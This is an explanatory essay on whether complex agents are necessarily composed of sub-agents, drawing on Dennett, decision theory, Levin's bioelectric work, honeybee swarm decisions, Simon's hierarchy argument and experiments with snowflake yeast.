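# Are complex agents necessarily made of smaller agents?

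## What it means to say that agents are made of agents

Many biologists, psychologists, philosophers and decision theorists think that anything complex enough to count as an agent is made of smaller agents, and that a self is the organisation that holds them together. Others think that an agent needs parts, as any machine does, but that none of those parts has to be an agent.

Suppose a woman wakes at six, having promised herself a run. Part of her wants to go and part of her wants to stay in bed. People often talk this way, and the parts they describe seem to have their own aims and even their own arguments, such as "you slept badly" or "you already skipped Tuesday." If she gets up, perhaps one part outlasted the other, and when we naturally say that she decided to, "she" is our name for the arrangement of parts that let it win.

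Now take a company that opens a factory abroad. The sales department wanted the factory, the finance department opposed it, and the people in both departments had their own careers to think of. Still, the company signed the contract, and the builders will sue the company if they aren't paid. Nobody doubts that the people in this case are agents, but there is doubt about whether the company is an agent over and above them. In the runner's case, the doubt is about whether the parts of the person are agents, since nobody doubts that the person is one.

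### Agents, parts and sub-agents

An agent is a system whose behaviour one can usefully explain by the goals it pursues and the information it uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts with a broader definition, a being with the capacity to act. Philip Pettit (2023) is closer to the definition used here, describing an agent as a system that acts to bring about goals or purposes, whether fixed or flexible. His earlier work with Christian List, summarised in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), set stricter conditions, requiring an agent to have beliefs of some kind and desires or preferences, and to be able to process the two so as to act on them. List and Pettit argue that companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can meet all these conditions. Because their conditions concern what the agent has rather than what helps someone explain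 its behaviour, the two definitions usually, but not always, agree on what counts as an agent.

A sub-agent is a part of an agent that is itself an agent. The larger agent is the whole agent (some authors write "superagent"). Nesting means agents inside agents, over two or more levels. A company with departments and employees has three levels if the departments count as agents, and four if the employees also have sub-agents.

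Having parts is not the same as having sub-agents. A car engine has hundreds of parts, and most of them have a job. The spark plug lights the fuel, the piston turns the explosion into movement, and the crankshaft turns the movement into rotation. But a spark plug fires when the current reaches it, whether or not there is any fuel to light. Nobody predicts it better by supposing that it wants to light the fuel and believes that some is there. The engine is organised, its parts depend on each other, and it would stop if you took one of several of them away, and none of this makes a spark plug an agent. (The thermostat that lets coolant through when the engine gets hot is a harder case, and people have proposed several tests for such parts.)

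Unlike an engine, a crowd is made of agents, but it still isn't a case of nested agents because the crowd itself is not an agent. *Hierarchical Agency* is a conversation between the AI model Claude and Jan Kulveit, a researcher who wants a mathematical theory of agents within agents. Claude suggested that a random crowd is better predicted from individual behaviour and the physics of crowds than by treating it as an agent with goals, and Kulveit agreed with the distinction. He says he doesn't yet have a satisfactory answer to what turns a collection of agents into a larger agent.

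### Three stances and one number

Whether it is useful to explain something by its goals depends on the alternatives. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) compared three ways of predicting what a chess-playing computer will do, which he called stances. From the physical stance, one traces the currents through the machine until it prints a move. This is possible in principle but hopeless in practice, so people mostly use the physical stance to predict breakdowns, such as that an unplugged computer will do nothing. From the design stance, one assumes that each part works as designed and works out the move from the program. From the intentional stance, one ascribes goals to the machine, such as checkmate, and information, such as where the pieces are, and then works out the most rational move. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their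 designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent had to use the intentional stance. Its predictions are risky because they assume that the machine is both working and well designed.

Dennett claims that people can predict the computer by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really has them. He treats the choice of stance as a practical matter. The same person may take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of one of his later essays, concludes that we should debate how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent instead of whether it is one.

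Kulveit applies the same test to both levels, so a system has sub-agents where it is useful to think of both the whole and its parts as agents. Dennett mentions that a designer might divide the chess computer into strategy-generators and consequence-testers, or more finely into multipliers and dividers, or into transistors and switches. All of these parts have a task, but a strategy-generator is a sub-agent only if one predicts it better by asking what its goal is than by reading its code, and a transistor surely isn't one. Awkwardly, this makes the answer depend partly on who is asking. Dennett accepts this for whole systems, since he holds that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's attempts to explain and predict it. If that is right, it must hold for sub-agents as well, and a programmer and a player could disagree about how many agents are in the computer without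 either being mistaken.

Decision theorists have a more exact picture of an agent with goals. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for the outcomes that the agent prefers, and so puts all of them on a single scale. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs that act:

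EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is the act, the sum runs over the outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of an outcome given the act, and U(o) is its utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three values were 4, 2 and 8 instead, she would rank the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so she should leave it. The utilities therefore have to reflect how strongly she prefers one outcome to another, as well as which she prefers.

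This describes an agent with one will. The agent can compare any two outcomes on the scale, and nothing in the formula represents a part that disagrees. The runner fits this description quite well, because assigning numbers to warmth, fitness and a broken promise determines her choice without a second party. But she also fits a description with two parties, each with its own utility function, and a rule for settling their disagreements.

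Decision theorists have proved that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from several philosophers that being able to represent someone with a utility function doesn't mean she has one. With different assumptions about her degrees of belief, we can also represent the same person as failing to maximise expected utility. I think the objection applies just as much to sub-agents. We can describe the runner as two parties, but this doesn't show that there are two parties in her, and describing her with a single utility function wouldn't show that there is only one.

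### What "inevitable" could mean

*Notes on Compositional Agency*, a set of working notes, asks whether agency is "universally/necessarily compositional", meaning made of smaller agents. These are different claims, since all complex agents could in fact be made of smaller ones even if other kinds were possible. A third claim falls between them: other kinds are possible, but the processes that actually produce complex agents can only build them from smaller ones.

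The weakest version of the claim is that every complex agent can be described as made of sub-agents. This is almost impossible to refute, because one can describe anything as made of agents, even by saying that a spark plug wants to fire. To have any content, the claim must be that such a description is always useful because it explains or predicts something that an account of the working parts would miss. It would then fail if someone found a complex agent whose parts we understand perfectly well from the design stance, and where talking about their goals added nothing.

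A stronger version, about origins, says that every process that produces complex agents, whether evolution, learning or engineering, produces nested ones. Refuting it requires a process that actually yields a complex agent without sub-agents, not just a design for one. For example, a player could play chess well by consulting a table that lists a good move for every possible position, and the table would have no sub-agents. But nobody could ever fill in such a table, so it doesn't refute the claim about origins. The claim also depends on which processes it covers, since it could be true of evolution but false of engineering.

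The strongest version of the claim is that no complex agent could work without being made of smaller agents. One clear counterexample would defeat it, even one that nobody could build, as long as it would work. The chess table looks like such a counterexample if it is an agent, but definitions of agency disagree on whether it is. Dennett says that we treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of their material or origin, and by that standard the table seems to qualify. It is doubtful that the table meets List and Pettit's conditions, since it has nothing much like beliefs or desires to process. A defender of the claim might also reply that a table of chess moves is large but not complex. Whether the table is a clear counterexample therefore depends on what counts as an agent and what counts as complex.

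The strongest claim implies the one about origins, because if no complex agent could work without sub-agents, no process could produce one that does. The converse does not hold. A long list of nested agents, from ant colonies to governments, supports the claim that complex agents generally are nested, but it cannot show that they had to be.

The word "complex" matters because if every agent consisted of smaller agents, the division would never end. A defender of the claim can avoid this regress by saying that the simplest agents have parts that aren't agents. Another way to avoid it is to treat agency as a matter of degree. *Notes on Compositional Agency* interprets the biologist Michael Levin as holding that there is no sharp line between agents and other things, and that a system with a given amount of agency consists of subsystems with slightly less. But if even a spark plug may count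 as an agent to some minute degree, the claim that agents are made of agents is hard to distinguish from the claim that they are made of parts.

### Two senses of "social"

People on several sides of this debate call agents, minds or selves "social", but not all in the same sense. Some mean the relations among the parts inside an agent. *The collective intelligence of evolution and development* (Watson and Levin, 2023), for example, describes a multicellular organism as "a society of cells" whose members compete, cooperate and coordinate their actions. Others mean an agent's relations with other agents outside it. These relations are the main concern of *No agent is an island* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper that objects to the habit of treating intelligence as a property of single agents without any social context. One of its examples is the game StarCraft II, which artificial agents mastered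 with the help of particular population structures.

Evidence for one sense is not evidence for the other, because an agent might learn everything it knows by playing against others and have no sub-agents, while a creature that had never met another of its kind might have thousands.

Whether something is inside or outside depends on which agent one has in mind. When sales and finance quarrel, each is dealing with another agent outside it, but for the company the quarrel is internal. Relations between levels are harder to classify this way. In an example from Kulveit, a company may want its employees to be more loyal. He also wants to describe cases where the whole agent gains agency at the expense of its sub-agents. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, which introduces the group he works with, argues that existing theories mostly work in one direction. Social choice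 theory, for instance, starts with individuals and combines their preferences into a collective one. The group wants something more like a "vertical game theory", in which influence runs both up and down.

### The positions

The broadest position is that all intelligence is collective, so every apparent individual is really a group of interacting parts. *All intelligence is collective intelligence* (Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues, 2023) defends this position, as do Watson and Levin. A related view is that complex agents can only come to exist by being assembled from simpler ones that already work. Some decision theorists argue that a consistent agent need not have a single utility function and can be a committee that changes course only if no member objects. Others see agents as coalitions whose members bargain over how to decide together and may be coalitions themselves; some of them,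 including Kulveit, are looking for a theory that works the same way at every level. One view in psychology, which the AI researcher Marvin Minsky made famous, is that the human mind is a society of parts. Another tradition holds that social organisation makes the self, and that people acquire their inner organisation through their dealings with others. Opponents of all these views hold that an agent's parts only have to do their jobs and can be as mindless as a spark plug, so an agent needs no sub-agents.

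## The view that every intelligence is a collective

Collective intelligence is the adaptive behaviour of a group that arises from its members' interactions, and researchers usually study it separately from the intelligence of a single animal or person. Falandays and colleagues doubt this distinction. They think intelligence is collective "all the way down", and that an apparent individual is a group whose members depend on each other so heavily that it looks like one thing. In what they call an argument by elimination, they go through the things that people call intelligent, find the same sort of group process in each, and ask what is left to call individual intelligence.

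Falandays and colleagues start with animals that live in groups. Locusts migrate in bands, and cannibalism may keep a band moving, as each locust chases those ahead and flees from those behind. The band still reaches better food than a lone locust could. In other groups the members cooperate, whether they are close relatives, strangers or different species that hunt together. Because these cases have so little in common, the paper can only state the requirements for collective intelligence abstractly. Individuals in a group must be able to interact, their interactions must lead the group to organise itself, and the resulting behaviour must be adaptive for the group.

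Bodies meet these requirements too. In one experiment, researchers scrambled the organs of a tadpole's face, and as the tadpole grew, the organs moved along unusual paths to form a largely normal frog's face. The cells have to stop dividing when the shape is right, although no single cell has direct information about the shape.

Brains are a harder case because many people picture the brain as a computer with a central executive that reads what the neurons represent. Falandays and colleagues object that a young brain produces too many neurons, which compete for input, and that this competition determines much of the brain's wiring. Brain regions also form temporary networks for particular tasks, sometimes within milliseconds, and an executive would already have to know the task to pick the right regions. What a neuron's activity represents also seems to change over time. In one study, rodents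 kept running a maze successfully while the responses of the relevant cells changed dramatically from day to day, so an executive would have to keep relearning the code.

Two people herding virtual sheep can fall into an efficient pattern of movement without seeing or speaking to each other. No one learns entirely alone, either. Someone who teaches herself the guitar depends on whoever made it and on generations of woodworkers before that. Falandays and colleagues describe even evolution as a collective search, in which a population that splits into partly isolated groups can explore more possibilities than one that stays together.

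But the guitar maker is not a part of the guitarist in the way that a cell is a part of a tadpole, so the example is no evidence that the guitarist has sub-agents. The elimination may also be incomplete. Falandays and colleagues contrast the brain with a man-made computer that performs logical operations on stored symbols. If that is a fair description of a chess program, the program is a candidate for individual intelligence, because its parts don't organise themselves. A whole culture of engineers produced the program, but that doesn't make the program itself a collective. Falandays and colleagues can accept some exceptions, since they present their view as a pragmatic stance and don't object to talk of individual intelligence where it is useful.

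### How a swarm chooses a nest

Honeybees provide the most detailed comparison between a group and a brain. In spring, several thousand workers leave the hive with their queen and cluster nearby for a few days, while several hundred of the oldest bees, the scouts, look for a new home. A scout that finds a suitable cavity returns and shows other scouts where it is by performing a waggle dance. She dances more intensely for a better site. When enough scouts support one site, the swarm prepares to fly there.

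Many models of decision-making in the brain work in much the same way. Separate populations of neurons accumulate noisy evidence for each option, and the first population to pass a threshold determines the choice. In many of these models, each population also inhibits the others, which helps ensure that only one option wins. Seeley et al. (2011) looked for the same inhibition among bees. Researchers already knew that foraging bees use a stop signal, a vibration of about 150 milliseconds that a bee usually delivers by butting her head against a dancer. A single signal rarely has an immediate effect, but the more signals a dancer receives, the more likely she is to stop dancing.

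The researchers set up two swarms, one at a time, on an island without natural cavities and gave each a choice between two identical nest boxes. They painted the scouts at one box pink and those at the other yellow, filmed the dances, and used a microphone to detect stop signals. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own. Once a swarm had chosen, the scouts signalled to dancers of both colours in proportion to their numbers, which probably helped get the bees back to the cluster before it flew. Two more swarms had only one box, and 26% of their dancers received stop signals during the choice, compared with 66% when there were two boxes.

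*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives equations for this process. If there are two sites, A and B, and scouts only stop dancers for the other site, then support for A changes at the rate

dx_A/dt = γ_A u + ρ_A u x_A − α_A x_A − β x_A x_B

Here x_A and x_B are the shares of scouts committed to sites A and B, and u is the share committed to neither. The γ term covers scouts that find A on their own, and the ρ term covers those that dancers recruit. Scouts abandon A spontaneously at rate α, and stop signals from B's supporters cause others to abandon it at a rate that depends on β.

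Seeley and his colleagues used models of this kind to work out what the signal does. If scouts convert each other directly, or send stop signals to every dancer they meet, a swarm with two equally good sites gets stuck with half its scouts supporting each. It might then never take off, or might start to break up in the air. If scouts direct stop signals at dancers for the other site often enough, the deadlock becomes unstable and the swarm settles on one site at random. If one site is sufficiently better, the swarm should choose it. The parallel with the brain is close, although the brain side rests on models of neural decisions rather than a comparable count of signals between neurons.

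### Levin's account of where a self ends

A swarm is clearly a collective, and Levin (2023) says in *Bioelectric networks* that a person is one too. He describes a person as a huge number of cells, but one who has goals and memories that "belong to the whole and not to its parts".

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Levin (2019) proposes that a self is a set of parts that work together towards particular goals. Its boundary encloses the events, near and far in space and time, that it can measure, model and try to affect. He calls this boundary a cognitive light cone, after the space-time diagrams of relativity. A tick has a small one, since it senses and acts on little beyond its immediate surroundings. A dog remembers a good deal, but it can't be made to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. A human's can be far larger, since some people worry about the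 eventual fate of the sun.

Levin uses "goal" as engineers do, to mean a state that a feedback system acts to reach or restore. A single cell's goals concern its own chemistry and its immediate surroundings. However, cells can connect to their neighbours through gap junctions, small channels that let electrical and chemical signals pass directly from one cell to the next. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) describes how cells joined in such a network can together sense and act over longer distances than any of them could alone, with more capacity for memory and prediction.

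A group of cells can also pursue goals that would make no sense for one cell. Developing kidneys make tubules of the same diameter whether the ring is formed by about ten cells or by a single cell, drastically enlarged by experimenters, that bends round on itself. A tubule's diameter is not normally a property of any one cell, but Levin argues that the group acts to achieve it. The cells keep smaller goals of their own, so a body contains many nested selves whose goals overlap and sometimes conflict.

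Striking evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. Experimenters can block a worm's gap junctions by soaking it in octanol, an alcohol. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that the drug becomes undetectable within a few hours of rinsing and does not alter the worm's genetic sequence. Yet fragments of one species treated this way sometimes regrew heads shaped like those of other species.

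In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) cut trunk fragments from planarians and briefly disturbed the electrical networks in them. Some fragments grew into two-headed worms and others into normal-looking ones, in a constant ratio. The Scientist reported that the normal-looking worms also held an altered body plan for regeneration in their cells' pattern of resting voltages, so they could regrow a different body if cut again.

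*Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that when experimenters cut two-headed *Dugesia japonica* worms again in plain water, the pieces regrew with two heads, long after the drug had left their tissues. Shifting the cells' voltage in one direction by other means also produces two heads, and shifting it in the opposite direction produces a worm with no head.

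This is good evidence that genes alone do not fix a worm's shape and that its tissues keep a record of what to rebuild, but weaker evidence that the tissues have goals. A light switch also stays where a brief push leaves it, and one could describe the worm's electrical network as a switch with several stable positions. Levin accepts such descriptions, since he says a goal can be modelled as an attractor, a state towards which a system tends to move. He thinks the choice of words is empirical, and that talk of goals is right if it helps us predict and control the system better than other ways of talking do.

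### Cancer as a smaller self

Levin explains cancer as the same process in reverse. When a cell's gap junctions close, it stops receiving the network's signals about what the body needs, and its light cone shrinks to the cell itself. The rest of the body is now its environment, so it multiplies and moves to wherever conditions are best, as its single-celled ancestors did. Its goals also span less time. Normal cells maintain a body for up to about a hundred years, whereas cancer cells may kill it, and themselves, within a year. In Levin's view, healthy cells are as selfish as cancer cells, but the self they work for is the whole body.

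This account predicts that disrupting communication between cells can cause cancer without genetic damage, and that restoring it can prevent cancer despite such damage. Levin cites experiments that support both predictions. In genetically normal tadpoles, reducing the voltage across the membranes of one population of cells (depolarising them) made the tadpoles' pigment cells turn metastatic. Increasing the voltage stopped human cancer genes from producing their usual tumours. The pigment cells also seem to change as a group, since in each tadpole either all of them convert or none do.

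Many evolutionary biologists describe cancer as cheating. A body depends on its cells to divide only when they should. A mutation that lets one cell divide more often gives its descendants an advantage over their neighbours, even if it eventually kills the body. Those descendants mutate further, and selection favours the ones that grow fastest or escape the immune system. This explains why tumours tend to accumulate mutations and why a drug that shrinks a tumour at first often stops working.

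The tadpole experiments count against the claim that cancer has to start with genetic damage, but they are weak evidence about how most human tumours start. They also don't rule out selection, which can act on any difference that cells pass to their descendants. Both accounts could be true of the same tumour if isolation from the network freed cells from its control and selection then determined which of them spread. But the two accounts have different implications for treatment. If Levin is right, doctors might reconnect some cancer cells to the collective instead of killing them.

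They also differ about whether the cells are agents. Levin holds that a cell pursues goals before, during and after its time in the collective. In the evolutionary account, "cheating" can be a figure of speech, because a line of cells that divides faster will become more common whether or not any of the cells pursues goals.

Levin has since taken the idea in several directions. The Levin Lab's *Peer-Reviewed Papers* lists a 2026 paper with F. Sacco and D. Sakthivadivel on how topology constrains self-organisation when parts interact only locally. Another from that year, with B. Lyons, treats the "cognitive glue" that holds a collective together as shared models of what is scarce. The comparison with economics has a long history. Falandays and colleagues cite Friedrich Hayek, who argued that market prices let people with only local knowledge reach a solution that a single mind with all the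 information might have reached.

### Does delegation make a system more adaptable?

Hayek's argument also appears in a more formal defence of collectives, Bennett's (2024) *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* Bennett defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system adapts, and he thinks living things are efficient because they delegate control to their parts. He describes every system as a stack of layers in which each layer is the behaviour of the one below, as an organ is the behaviour of its cells and a program is the behaviour of a chip.

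Delegating control is different from dividing up work. Engineers can split a job among many graphics chips, but a chip taken out of the computer does nothing. A cell, by contrast, keeps pursuing goals as long as it is alive.

Bennett's theorem, the Law of the Stack, concerns what he calls the weakness of a policy. A policy constrains what a system does, and it is weaker if it leaves more possibilities open. Bennett argues that a system should prefer the weakest policy that does the job, because it is the most likely to keep working in new circumstances. If W_lower is the number of possibilities that a layer's policy leaves open, and W_upper is the number left open by the weakest correct policy in the layer above, then

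W_upper ≤ 2^(W_lower)

The proof is that each possibility the lower policy leaves open supplies at most one word to the upper layer's vocabulary, and n words can form at most 2^n statements. If the lower policy leaves three possibilities open, the upper layer has at most three words and eight statements, so no policy there can leave more than eight possibilities open. Tightening the lower policy to two possibilities reduces the limit to four.

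Bennett concludes that current AI is less adaptable than living things because it learns only in its upper layers, on top of hardware that doesn't change. He doesn't think this has to be true of all computers, since engineers could build chips that reconfigure themselves.

The theorem supports Bennett's conclusion less than it seems to. It only limits how many possibilities the upper layer can have, and raising that limit doesn't mean the layer will reach it. The limit may also be too high to matter, because a lower policy with only 100 possibilities already allows 2^100, or about 10^30, in the layer above. Bennett gives examples in which delegation seems to help, such as leaderless drone swarms and armies that leave decisions to the units closest to the action, but he says they are meant to build intuition and are not comparative evidence. The theorem also can't show that an adaptable system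 needs sub-agents, because W only counts possibilities and is the same whether the parts choose among them in pursuit of their own goals or an engineer sets the parts from outside.

Bennett also generalizes Levin's account of cancer. If the constraints on a collective become so tight that none of the policies open to its members is correct for the whole, the collective loses its identity and some members may break away to pursue their own goals. Levin's cancer cell leaves because it has lost contact with the other cells, whereas a member of Bennett's collective may leave because it is controlled too tightly from above. Loosening control might help in Bennett's case but might do nothing for a cell that no longer receives signals.

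### From intelligent wholes to intelligent parts

Even if interacting parts carry out every intelligent act, the parts need not be intelligent. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* points out that most bees in a colony never visit any of the possible nest sites, and most of those that do visit only one. The colony still agrees on the best site, even though hardly any of its members could compare them. A bee is surely an agent, since she can find a cavity, judge it and fly home, but the equation for the swarm includes only the rates at which bees change sides. It would work equally well for simple robots that changed sides at the same rates.

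Falandays and colleagues describe an even clearer case, an artificial neural network that Falandays had developed with other researchers. Each node adjusts its connections to its neighbours to keep its activity close to a target, which it also adjusts, and it sends out a spike when it has too much energy. When Falandays and three others later connected the network to a simple agent that could see and move, it learned to follow moving objects, avoid walls and play Pong without any reward. Falandays and colleagues describe neurons in such networks as interested only in their own survival. But each node is a few lines of arithmetic, and a programmer can predict it perfectly from the design stance.

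If the node isn't an agent, this network is a collective that behaves intelligently without any sub-agents. One could call the node an agent because it has a target and acts to stay near it, but by that standard a thermostat is an agent too. Falandays and colleagues don't have to choose, because they sometimes describe the members of a collective as individuals and sometimes only as interacting parts. The evidence supports the claim about interacting parts much better than the claim about intelligent individuals.

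They also have a reason to want fairly stupid parts. They warn against explaining a person's intelligence by a homunculus, a little person in the head who reads the brain's activity, because the homunculus's intelligence would need explaining too. Likewise, if the members of a collective were as intelligent as the whole, their intelligence would still need explaining.

### Is there a smallest agent?

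If every agent contained smaller agents, the division would never end. But a person's cells and their networks of molecules are ultimately made of atoms, which don't seem to pursue anything. So at some level there must be an agent with no agents inside it, and one such agent refutes the claim that all agents have sub-agents.

Gradualists reply that agency is a matter of degree. *Notes on Compositional Agency* expresses Levin's view as a formula in which a system with an agency score of x has parts that score x − ε, where ε is small. Whether there is still a smallest agent depends on how ε changes from level to level. If a person scores 1 and each level down scores 0.1 less, the score reaches zero after ten levels, so the agents at the ninth level have a little agency but are made of parts with none. If each level instead has 90% of the score of the one above, the score falls below 0.1 after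 22 levels but never reaches zero, and even an atom has some agency.

The title of a 2026 paper by Levin and Richard Watson, *Machines all the way up and cognition all the way down*, suggests that Levin prefers a series without an end. But he had earlier proposed a starting point, homeostasis, which he calls the "atom" of cognition. Homeostasis is the process of keeping some quantity within a range. A homeostatic system has to measure the quantity, compare it with the range and act on the difference, and Levin says that someone who inspected the components one by one might not see the goal. On this account, the simplest agents have parts without goals. That ends the regress, but it also means that agency can arise from parts that have none, so Levin needs another reason why a large agent could not arise in the same way. Those who think that complex agents must be assembled from simpler ones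 try to find that reason in evolution.

If everything has at least a trace of agency, then agents are trivially made of agents. The claim that the parts have only *slightly* less agency than the whole is more interesting, because it could be false. By the light-cone measure, this claim looks false for a person and a single cell, since a person may plan decades ahead and a cell cannot. A gradualist would have to show that tissues, organs and brain regions fill the gap in small steps. Nobody can yet check whether they do, because Levin's measure is, as he admits, only semi-quantitative and needs much more work.

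Sometimes the parts may even have more agency than the whole. *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that organisations of more than about a thousand people communicate too poorly to have complex values, and so mainly try to survive. If that is right, a large company or a state has simpler goals than nearly everyone in it, and subtracting a small ε from its score would not give its members' scores.

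Levin's own standard suggests a better test of the claim that every agent has sub-agents. He thinks overlooking cognition where attributing it would improve prediction and control is as much a mistake as seeing it everywhere. Researchers can therefore test the claim one system at a time. It would gain support if doctors found that they could control tumours better by restoring the cells' old goals than by targeting their molecules. It would fail for the network that plays Pong if talk of the nodes' goals added nothing to the programmer's description of them.

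## The view that complex agents must be assembled from simpler ones

Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and wrote early AI programs, made the main argument for this view in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He argued that a complex system takes far less time to build from stable parts than in one go. The paper covers complex systems of every kind, from crystals to empires, and uses this argument to explain why so many of them are hierarchies. By a hierarchy, Simon meant a system whose subsystems have subsystems of their own, down to some lowest level, as organs are made of tissues and tissues are made of cells. No part has to give orders to another.

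### The two watchmakers

Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Their phones ring often, and when either man puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch in a single run of 1,000 steps, so he loses all his work on that watch when he takes a call. Hora puts ten parts together into a unit that holds together on its own, joins ten of these units into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, but loses only the one he is working on when the phone rings.

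Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch if there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each step. He multiplied three ratios. Tempus has to complete one assembly per watch, and Hora 111. Tempus loses about 100 steps per interruption on average, 20 times as many as Hora, who loses about 5. Tempus finishes about 44 attempts in a million (0.99^1000), whereas Hora finishes nine in ten (0.99^10), so Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each completed assembly. Multiplying 20 by 20,000 and dividing by 111 gives about 3,600, which Simon rounded up.

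An exact calculation gives about half of Simon's figure. If p is the chance of an interruption, an attempt at an assembly of k pieces lasts (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p steps on average, and it takes 1/(1 − p)^k attempts to finish one. The expected number of steps is the product of the two:

E = ((1 − p)^(−k) − 1) / p

For Tempus, k is 1,000 and E is about 2.3 million. For Hora, k is 10 and E is about 10.6, so his 111 assemblies take about 1,170 steps, and Tempus needs about 2,000 times as many. Simon's estimate of this ratio is higher because he counted 5 steps for every attempt Hora makes. Interrupted attempts do average about 5 steps, but nine in ten attempts succeed and take all ten, so the overall average is 9.6. In *Planning for Interruptions*, Growney (1981) got almost the same totals but reported a ratio of 39,000, because she compared only the steps lost to interruptions, and Hora loses just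 59.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With one interruption in 1,000 steps, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,120. With no interruptions, Tempus needs 1,000 and Hora 1,110, because joining the units takes extra steps. Tempus is already faster if the phone rings once in 5,000 steps.

Simon applied the same reasoning to evolution. Suppose parts drift into a small volume and may drift apart again before the next one arrives, unless they have reached a stable arrangement. If there are stable arrangements of s units at every level, each level takes about the same time, proportional to 1/(1 − p)^s, and a system of n parts needs only log_s n levels, which is three for a watch. This assumes that the units at each level form at the same time, not one after another as on Hora's bench. The process needs no goal, because parts meet at random and stable combinations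 last until more parts arrive. Simon concluded that hierarchies are common because other complex forms would take too long to evolve.

### Near-decomposability

Simon also explained how people can understand such systems without following every part. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are strong and those between subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem in such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

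His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between the rooms let a little heat through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures even out within each room in hours but take days to even out between rooms. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how temperatures will change throughout the building. In the matrix of heat flows, the entry r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is at most some small number ε.

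Very few possible matrices have this structure, but Simon thought that many natural and social systems do. Employees, for example, deal mostly with people in their own department. Near-decomposability gives a part a boundary, which a sub-agent needs, since there would be little point in ascribing goals to a part whose behaviour depended equally on everything around it. But a boundary of this kind isn't enough to make something an agent, since a room has one too and nobody ascribes goals to it.

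### The major transitions

The evolutionary version of the argument starts with living parts. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described much of the history of life as a series of major transitions, in which units that once reproduced alone came to reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. Their examples, some of which Falandays and colleagues list, include free nucleic acids joining into chromosomes, independent cells becoming the mitochondria and chloroplasts inside other cells, single cells becoming multicellular organisms, and some insects coming to pass on their genes only as colonies.

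Daniel McShea's *Three Trends in the History of Life* (2015) dates the first bacteria to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first eukaryotic cells (cells with a nucleus, which arose from an association of bacteria) to 2 billion, the first multicellular individuals to 600 million and the first colonies of such individuals to 480 million. Simon had suggested, without meaning it too literally, that each new level might take roughly as long to appear as the one before. The first two gaps fit this well, at 1.5 and 1.4 billion years, but the third is only 120 million. McShea also warns that these dates record only the highest level any organism had reached, which can rise just because life becomes more diverse, without any general tendency towards nesting.

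Multicellularity has arisen in at least 25 separate lineages according to *Genetics of a de novo origin of undifferentiated multicellularity*, though *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* gives a more cautious figure of at least a dozen. However, Bingham and Ratcliff (2024), in *A nonadaptive explanation for macroevolutionary patterns in the evolution of complex multicellularity*, count only five origins of large organisms with many specialised cell types, all among eukaryotes rather than bacteria or other cells without a nucleus. So cells join up fairly easily, but the result usually stays simple. In the simulations in *Adaptive evolutionary trajectories in complexity*, populations under a constant stress could also lose multicellular stages with different cell types after gaining them, even though every mutation was beneficial.

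These repeated origins are good evidence that assembly is a common route to complex organisms. It is harder to say whether it is the only route, but as far as anyone knows, nothing like an animal has evolved as a single large, complex cell in billions of years of evolution.

### Snowflake yeast

Researchers can watch the first steps of such a transition in the laboratory. In 2012 William Ratcliff and his colleagues reported that yeast, which normally lives as single cells, had evolved into branching clusters that look like snowflakes. They let the yeast settle in liquid and started each new culture with the yeast that sank fastest, which favoured clusters because they sink faster than single cells. Clusters can evolve in as little as seven days, according to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, because they need only one mutation, the loss of a gene called ACE2. Without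 it, daughter cells stay attached to their mothers. A cluster grows until the tension among its cells snaps a connection, and the piece that breaks off grows into a new cluster.

*Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits* describes a much longer experiment, in which the researchers deleted both copies of ACE2 themselves and chose an ancestor that lived without oxygen. They grew five populations for 600 days, each in 10 millilitres of liquid, and selected the larger clusters every 24 hours by letting them settle. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* reports that after 400 to 600 rounds the clusters were 20,000 times larger than the ancestor and 10,000 times tougher. Three changes made this possible. The cells packed together less densely, so they jammed against each other less. The bonds between mother and daughter cells became larger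 and stronger. The branches also became entangled, so a cluster could break only if many bonds broke at once.

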